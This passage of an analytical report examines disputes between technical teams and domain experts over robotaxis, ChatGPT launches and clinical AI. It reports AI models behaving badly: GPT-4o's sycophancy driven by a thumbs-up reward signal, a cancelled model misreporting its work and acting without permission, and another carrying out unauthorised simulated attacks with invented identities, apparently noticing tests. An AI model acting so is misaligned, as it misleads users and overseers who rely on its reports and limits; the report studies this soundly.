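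Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly after a collision. If so, an attempt to fix one safety problem made another worse. This is conjecture, and neither investigation set out to examine Cruise's wider safety practices. Still, the possibility is a reason for companies trying to reduce blocked roads to also check what their cars do after a crash.

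The crash is weak evidence of how often Cruise's cars hurt people. It was the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. By the benchmark Waymo now uses, human drivers in San Francisco would have about two crashes causing serious injury or death over that distance. But the crash exposed a dangerous fault that could recur, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Koopman counts the earlier interference with emergency crews among the warnings that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too soon. That is a reasonable reading, since the cars handled unusual situations badly in both the interference and the crash. However, no firefighter had reported this fault.

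### What Cruise did not tell regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Cruise's representatives did not mention it in the briefings, but they played, or tried to play, a video that showed it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) left out the dragging, and reporters saw a video that ended before it. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

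These details come from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. The firm had good access to Cruise's documents but did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, which automatically suspended its passenger service under the commission's rules. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and later laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman argues that the failure to disclose probably did more than the crash to force the shutdown. The Frisc's *Cruise Robotaxis Were Banned From SF Streets* later described the company as "gone",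 with Waymo still operating in the city.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's crash record has held up much better. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study comparing 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026.

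| Crashes per million miles | Waymo, all cities | Human benchmark, all cities | Waymo, San Francisco | Human benchmark, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.32 | 1.93 |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. The human benchmark comes from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, leaving out freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles, and comparing Waymo's cars with the number of crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should.

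They also raise the human injury figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. This correction uses a national estimate that may not fit every city, but without it the human figure would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than the average driver is too low a standard. Waymo answers that the comparison measures its cars' effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers travel. That is a fair reason to use the average driver, but a city can't tell from the comparison whether Waymo is safer than a careful professional taxi driver. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, and Quartz (2026) notes that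 Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, read descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 involving several companies' driverless or supervised vehicles (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a company's name. They judged that 22% were, or might be, serious enough to report. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes of this kind with police-reported crashes among human drivers.

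IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall, based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than the 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports there. IIHS included crashes that damaged only property, and its data ended in 2024. It also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, without adjusting for the busier streets where Waymo mostly operates. The method depends on judgment, but the results support Waymo's main claim without relying on Waymo's corrections.

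Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage data. They found that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were possibly serious enough for a police report, compared with 18% to 19% for the others, but that share does not show how often Cruise crashed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports to NHTSA, but it can compare only types of crash, not crash rates. Crash data without mileage, like the fire department's log, cannot show how often incidents happen per mile driven.

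A fleet with a low crash rate can still have specific faults. Teoh and colleagues mention that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, opened an inquiry in 2026 after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. CBT News' *Waymos safer than humans* reports that Waymo has continued to enter new cities despite "a string of recent recalls" and federal scrutiny.

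### A measure that would have counted both

The crash statistics could not settle the fire department's complaint because they don't count cars that block fire engines without crashing. Waymo's comparison also leaves out collisions in which nothing touches its car, which is reasonable because police records for human drivers leave them out too. But if two other vehicles collided while steering around a stalled Waymo, the crash would not count against Waymo.

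The fire department had counted incidents without knowing how many miles the cars had driven. The city acknowledged that most of the traffic blockages it had documented did not involve Waymo, but said it could not tell whether Waymo performed better or drove less. Suppose Cruise had 40 incidents and Waymo 10. If Cruise drove two million miles and Waymo half a million, both had 20 incidents per million miles. If each drove a million, Cruise's rate was four times Waymo's. The first result would be a reason to limit both companies and the second a reason to limit mainly Cruise, but the commission approved both on the same day.

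Regulators could have measured how many minutes each company's cars delayed emergency crews per million miles driven. The companies knew their mileage and could record when and where each car stopped. Fire dispatchers could match those records with their crews' routes and arrival times. To show the effect on the department, regulators could also have reported delays per thousand emergency calls, which would rise as the fleet grew even if each car caused delays no more often.

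The department's renamed form covered only autonomous vehicles, so it could not show whether they were worse than human drivers, who also double-park and fail to pull over. Firefighters had good reason to think each blockage lasted longer with nobody in the car to move it, but without the same figures for human drivers, nobody could say how much longer.

Such a measure would also have let regulators weigh delays against crashes. By Waymo's current figures, its cars have about six fewer injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco than human drivers do. Delays to emergency crews would cancel that benefit only if they did as much harm as six injury crashes over the same distance, which seems unlikely given Waymo's incidents on record. Cruise's crash record in 2023 showed no comparable benefit, so even modest delays were a strong argument against letting it expand. With crash and delay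 figures for each company, the commission could have approved larger fleets in stages and treated Cruise and Waymo differently.

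## ChatGPT launches: testers' doubts and mental-health advisers' objections

OpenAI decides for itself when to change ChatGPT, whereas the robotaxi companies needed California regulators' approval to expand. Disagreements about whether a change to ChatGPT is safe therefore mostly take place inside OpenAI. In April 2025 the company released an update even though some of its testers had doubts, and withdrew it within days. In 2026 it shelved a planned "adult mode" that its mental well-being advisers had objected to.

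### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT. An update that reached users on 24 and 25 April made its responses sycophantic, or too focused on pleasing users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had gone through OpenAI's usual review. One step was an A/B test, in which a company gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

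| Review step | What OpenAI looked at | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model came across to staff who spent a lot of time using it | Some testers worried about its tone and style; some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly whether malicious users could get dangerous help, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Nothing that stopped the launch |
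| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these steps included a test for sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the review did not yet include that research. The company had tests for deception and made-up facts, but it used them mostly to track progress, not to block launches.

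OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a vague sense among some testers that something was wrong. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. A week later it said this had been "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

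### How flattery raised the score

In this stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and software scores each answer and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

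Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job and put all their savings into a weak business idea. A candid answer points out the weaknesses, and a flattering one praises the user's courage. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Share of users who give a thumbs-up | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Total if thumbs-up counts for 10% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
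| Total if thumbs-up counts for 40% | 0.68 | 0.74 |

At 10%, training favours the candid answer. Once the thumbs-up counts for more than 25%, training favours the flattering one.

If the company then runs an A/B test, the old model gets a thumbs-up from 50% of users and the new one from 80%. The result accurately shows that users prefer the new model's answers, but it can't reveal the flattery as a fault, because the flattery raised the score. Adding more users to the test would only make the company more confident in its mistake. The chest X-ray models had a similar problem when their developers tested them on labels with the same errors as the training labels.

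The other A/B measures offered little protection, because people may also choose the flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison and use a chatbot more if it always agrees with them.

The thumbs-up signal is a likely but unproven cause of the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and in some cases memory made the sycophancy worse. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but those tests did not show how the changes would work together.

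A better test would be independent of whether the user was pleased. For example, testers could show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check whether its assessment changed. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its review.

### What the testers' doubts were worth

The testers were experienced model designers with a thorough knowledge of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. They were part of the technical team rather than outside clinicians, but they worked more like domain reviewers, using the model and judging its answers. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, so OpenAI did not ignore a warning from them about it.

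The testers' remark that the model felt slightly off is also hard to judge. It would have been weak evidence if testers had said the same about several earlier updates that turned out well, and OpenAI did not report how often that had happened. But waiting would have done little harm, because ChatGPT already had a working model. The remark was reason enough to spend a few more days asking the testers what they had noticed and looking for more examples.

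Outside clinicians might have seen the danger more clearly, since a psychiatrist knows why it can be harmful to agree with everything a manic or delusional patient says. OpenAI acknowledged that many people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had not been a main focus of its safety work. But even a psychiatrist might have missed the problem in a short spot check, because one overly warm answer can look harmless. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which are better suited to finding harm that builds up gradually.

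In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches on the basis of "qualitative signals" even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even small updates. OpenAI did not say how strong a tester's doubts would have to be to block a launch, which was the difficult question in April.

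### The plan for an adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the announcement surprised OpenAI's staff. Hours earlier, the company had introduced its Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of eight researchers and other experts.

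OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and its members unanimously objected. They thought erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access them. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told members that it would go ahead despite their concerns.

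The feature would have been limited to text at first. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that a company spokesperson described it as smut rather than pornography. That distinction answers neither of the council's objections, since people can become attached to a chatbot through text alone.

### How many minors would get through

OpenAI planned to predict users' ages with software instead of checking everyone's identity documents. The Journal reported that the software at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults, which would be about 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10% of users, but that figure may not be comparable because it may also count adults mistaken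 for minors.

The same software could look very good by another measure. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Suppose that 800 million were adults and that the software wrongly classed 5% of them as minors. It would then admit 760 million adults and 12 million minors, so more than 98% of the people it admitted would be adults. An engineer could cite the 98% while a child psychologist objected to the 12 million, and both figures would be accurate. A stricter threshold would keep out more minors but also more adults, who would then have to prove their age another way.

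OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Both claims may be true, but an error rate that is acceptable for choosing a homework helper's tone may be far too high for controlling access to erotica. The 12 million figure includes minors who could have got access but might not have used it, and the software may have improved since. But it leaves out minors who borrow an adult's account, which is closer to what the council was worried about.

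OpenAI has since had trouble with other protections for young people. In August 2026 it began trying to enrol them automatically in a stricter version of ChatGPT (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). By October the nonprofit Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that its safeguards did not work as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The test results lend some support to the council's doubts about protecting minors, although nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test an adult mode.

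### Dependence and adults' freedom to choose

The evidence was weaker for the council's other objection, that erotica would make more people dependent on ChatGPT. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. In one, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, alleges that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him more than 200 times. If these allegations are true, they show that ChatGPT could be dangerous to vulnerable people, but not that erotica would increase dependence. OpenAI employees had similar worries, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and the loss of real relationships.

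The GPT-4o update showed that OpenAI could unintentionally make a model reinforce harmful feelings, and that its usual measures of user satisfaction might not reveal this. A company that judged an erotic chatbot by how much people liked and used it could easily take users' dependence on it as a sign of success.

Altman defended the feature by saying that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults" and was not "the elected moral police of the world". Adults can legally read erotic novels in many countries, and most people would not want a bookshop to refuse to sell them one for the sake of their mental health. OpenAI's refusal may also protect few people, because smaller companies that attract less scrutiny already sell AI-generated erotica. Some users might be safer with a large company that has more to lose.

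This is a good argument against banning erotica just because some people disapprove of it. It is less convincing as an answer to the council, because a chatbot, unlike a novel, can reply to a lonely user and remember what they said last week. The argument also depends on being able to tell who is an adult, so someone could accept Altman's principle and still think OpenAI should wait for better age checks.

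### Why OpenAI shelved it

OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company said it wanted to carry out long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported still no launch date.

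Some employees and investors also objected. The employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and the investors thought the "relatively small upside" did not justify the risk to the company's reputation. Engineers had trouble getting models to write erotica reliably after training them to avoid it, and when they used training data with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from staff and investors and does not mention the council.

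We can't tell how much the council's objection mattered. OpenAI continued with the plan for about two months after the objection, so it was evidently not enough by itself. But the company's final explanation, that it needed to study emotional attachment, is close to what the council had said in January. The Journal had also made the objection public by then, which may have given investors another reason to worry.

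The council's role has been clearer in less contentious work. OpenAI said in February that it was working with the council and a network of physicians on a feature that lets adult users name a trusted person for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of alignment test, which check whether a model behaves as people want. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

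*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) adds that the model had become more persistent, which helps it finish a task but may also lead it to do things nobody authorised.

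OpenAI's safety testing has improved since April 2025, when its tests for deception were mostly a way to track progress. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled model, the company had alignment tests that could stop even its own staff from using a new model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now describes controls at each stage from training to release.

But OpenAI faced a different choice over GPT-6.1 Astra than it had over GPT-4o, because Astra's test results were bad and OpenAI's researchers were also worried. The decision therefore can't show whether the company would keep its promise to block a model that scored well but made testers uneasy. Engineers are also well placed to measure Astra's faults, since they can check a model's account of its work against a log of what it did, but such a log wouldn't show whether a user was becoming dependent on a chatbot.

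In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel the model but should not have been the one to decide, because AI companies have strong financial reasons to release their best models. Some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to a competitor, Anthropic.

Good results on a company's own alignment tests can also be misleading. One test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* checks whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Jackson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models, sometimes inventing identities to deceive software developers.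 The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the result may not show how it would behave in real use. However, it also attacked targets it had described as real.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes mostly negative reactions from users and writes that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader would score highly, even when the user wanted something else. If this one critic's assessment is right, the fault is similar to GPT-4o's, except that the model has learned to please an automated grader instead of the user.

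## Which errors each group catches and misses

In nearly all of the eight cases, the domain reviewers were more cautious than the technical team. The clearest exception was in Thailand, where Google's engineers made the eye-screening model reject photographs that nurses thought they could read. The nurses' case and the ChatGPT launches each have two rows in the table because each involved two disputes.

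| Case | More cautious | What the technical team measured | What domain reviewers looked at | Error at stake | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | Hospital researchers | Ranking of patients against billing-based labels | Sepsis found before doctors acted | Missed sepsis, false alarms | Outside tests found weak ranking, but alerts sped up treatment in one trial |
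| Sepsis alerts on American wards | Nurses | Accuracy and treatment times | Individual patients, time spent checking | Harm from acting on an alert | Mostly individual reports, which don't show how often nurses were right |
| Eye screening in Thailand | Engineers | Disease missed on unclear photographs | Patients' journeys to a specialist | Missed disease against needless travel | Specialist review of rejected photographs spared some patients the trip |
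| Chest X-ray AI | Radiologists | Scores against labels taken from reports | The X-rays themselves | Missed disease in untreated patients | Many labels were wrong, and one model did worse on patients without chest drains |
| Breast screening AI | Radiologists | Tumours the software could flag | Results in ordinary clinics | Missed cancers, needless recalls | Early software did not help; modern AI found more cancers in a large trial |
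| Health chatbots | Outside clinicians | Answers scored against doctors' checklists | Advice in written emergencies | Emergencies rated as less urgent | Newer models repeated some failures, but doctors dispute one of the labels |
| Legal research tools | Academic testers | Whether a cited case exists | Whether it supports the claim | Bad law in a brief | Courts have seen many real cases cited for the wrong thing |
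| Robotaxis | Fire department | Crashes per mile | Blocked crews and fire stations | Crashes against delays | Waymo's crash rate stayed low; Cruise lost its permits; regulators had no figures for delays per mile |
| GPT-4o update | Some expert testers | Users' ratings and usage | The model's tone | Flattery that harms users | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
| ChatGPT's adult mode | Mental well-being advisers | How well software predicted age | Dependence, access by minors | Harm to users against adults' freedom | OpenAI shelved it, so the objection remains untested |

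Later evidence mostly supported the cautious side on Epic's first model, the chest X-ray labels, the legal citations and the GPT-4o update, but was mixed in the other cases.

Most of the domain reviewers' best objections were about what a test had measured, such as billing codes instead of sepsis, or what it had left out, such as blocked fire engines. The reviewers were much less able to say how often a fault occurred. The two groups also overlapped, as in the work on Epic's label and on the chest drains.

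Ten well-publicised disputes are weak evidence for a general rule, so studies that compared experts with models more directly are also useful.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system, which produced readable rules, learned a rule that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

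The rule correctly described the records, in which asthmatic patients with pneumonia died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains that the asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to account for the difference.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, and that asthmatic patients die 5% of the time in intensive care but would die 20% of the time at home. A model trained on the hospital's records would predict a 5% risk for asthmatics, which looks low enough to send them home. If the hospital did so, four times as many of them would die. Testing the model on more of the hospital's past patients would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatics in those records received intensive care and did die 5% of the time.

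The modellers were the first to question the rule. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that they asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting, and adds that nobody needs medical training to find it odd. The doctors worked out the reason because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. Intensive care was not among the 46 items recorded for each patient in one of the datasets.

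The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they could not see what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get prompt treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

Their caution turned out to be reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, readable model on the old records. It again rated patients with asthma as low-risk, along with patients who had a history of chest pain. Caruana says the same of heart disease, and thinks the original network had probably learned all three patterns. In the 1990s, nobody had asked the doctors about chest pain because the rule-based system had not produced a rule about it. The doctors' knowledge helped only once a readable model had given them a specific claim to consider.

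### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the child would later enter care or be reported again. If the score for entering care was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

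A software fault then fed the model incorrect information, often zeros for things that were in the county's records. In an analysis of 11,802 reports, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and what they had done.

Workers investigated 66% of the reports that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those marked only because of an error. They responded much more strongly to scores that were too low. Among reports displayed with a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of them led the county to provide services, compared with 15% for the other reports in that range.

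This is good evidence that experienced workers don't follow a score blindly, but weaker evidence that they could tell when a score was wrong. They had the call and the original records, so a worker who relied on those and paid little attention to the score would have produced much the same results. They could also have done so without knowing that the software had a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the information behind each score.

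The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated reports with these scores about as often as correctly scored ones. A call worker may worry more about overlooking a child in danger than about an unnecessary visit, and so look harder for reasons to distrust a low score. Judges in Maryland showed the opposite tendency in a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. When clerical errors changed the recommended sentences for violent crimes, the judges were more likely to accept a mistakenly lenient recommendation than a mistakenly harsh one.

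### Clinicians given a biased model

Clinicians did much worse in a randomised experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

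Some of the AI predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw a heat map like those CheXNeXt produced with each prediction.

| Change in accuracy from 73% | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
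| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased model sometimes highlighted bones instead of lungs, because bone density reveals a patient's age. Even so, the difference between −11.3 and −9.1 points could have been due to chance.

The harm from bad predictions was about four times the benefit from good ones. If those effects held in practice, a model without heat maps would make clinicians less accurate overall once it was biased for more than about 20% of their patients (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3)). But clinicians may take less care in a survey than with a real patient.

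A clinician who sees one case at a time would struggle to notice this kind of bias, because pneumonia is a believable diagnosis for an 80-year-old who can't breathe. The fault becomes obvious only when somebody compares the model's answers for many older patients. Oakden-Rayner likewise found the mislabelled X-rays by looking at many images with the same label.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps may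 somewhat overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because the right ones may have raised accuracy.

Doctors can also sense that an answer is poor without being able to improve on it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed patients before and after seeing a chatbot's answer. When the chatbot's answer was biased, they tended to rate it as neutral or poor, but their second diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the chatbot's reasoning did not help.

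Clinicians can make the opposite mistake and fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

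People show automation bias when they accept a computer's wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and algorithm aversion when they reject a computer's advice that is better than their own judgment. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias has involved diagnosis or monitoring, as in a cockpit, while most research on algorithm aversion has involved forecasts of what people will do. Hospital staff may make both mistakes.

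### Faults that appear only across many patients

Some errors are almost impossible to see in a single case. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a commercial model that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The model predicted what patients' care would cost rather than how ill they were, and less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because they had less access to care.

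Suppose patients qualify for help if a model predicts that their care will cost $10,000 next year. A white patient with three chronic illnesses might cost that much, while a Black patient who has more trouble getting appointments might cost that much only with four. A model that predicted both costs perfectly would give the two patients the same score. Its developers could therefore report excellent accuracy, and a doctor looking at either patient's score would have no reason to object.

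A clinician who knew about unequal access could still have questioned the use of cost as a substitute for illness, which is in principle the same objection that hospital researchers raised to Epic's billing-based label. But the clinician could only have guessed at the size of the problem. The researchers who studied this model calculated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They needed data on a large population to show that, and a technical team could have done the same comparison before selling the model.

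### Statistical rules against expert judgment

Psychologists have compared experts with statistical rules for almost a century. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 prisoners. A researcher counted how many of 21 favourable factors applied to each man, while three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

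Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies that compared expert and statistical predictions about health and human behaviour. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was fairly large, such as 60% correct against 50%. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the statistical method, 64 showed no real difference and eight favoured the experts. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the statistical method used and more. Additional training and experience made little difference to the results.

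The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which many of them would probably consider their strength. Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which experts did better but could not find one, because the eight cases in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common.

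This is strong evidence against letting an expert overrule a sound statistical prediction on a hunch, and models have improved greatly since 2000. But all these studies took the outcome as given and compared how well experts and models predicted it. The pneumonia model would have done better than doctors on that measure. A doctor who rated asthmatic patients as high-risk would have been marked wrong for each one who survived, despite understanding a danger that the model's predictions didn't reflect.

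Grove and Meehl also left out studies in which experts could decline to make a prediction while the statistical method had to produce one for everyone. That made the comparison fairer, because otherwise the experts could have skipped the hardest cases. The exclusion also means the results provide little evidence about an expert who recognises an unusual case and asks for another test, as a good nurse or doctor often does.

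### When experts disagree with each other

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), the study of mental-health experts mentioned earlier, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers after a 90-minute training session. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the answers. The rest came from disagreement among the psychiatrists and measurement error.

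The psychiatrists agreed least about whether a chatbot had made its limits clear. One gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 on this question, because hardly any explicitly reminded the user that the answer came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave an answer a 4, the first nearly always gave it a 2, so averaging their scores would usually give a 3, a rating that neither of them thought was right.

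More detailed instructions can greatly improve agreement among clinicians. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians use a 30-item form to rate 90 simulated conversations, many of them about suicide, with three clinicians rating each conversation. The items covered specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. The clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The three psychiatrists' agreement was 0.15 on the same kind of scale.

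The two studies differed in other ways too. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the form, and the researchers gave them feedback as they went along. Even so, the clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of their verdicts. In the most common type of disagreement, one clinician rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and another as potentially very harmful.

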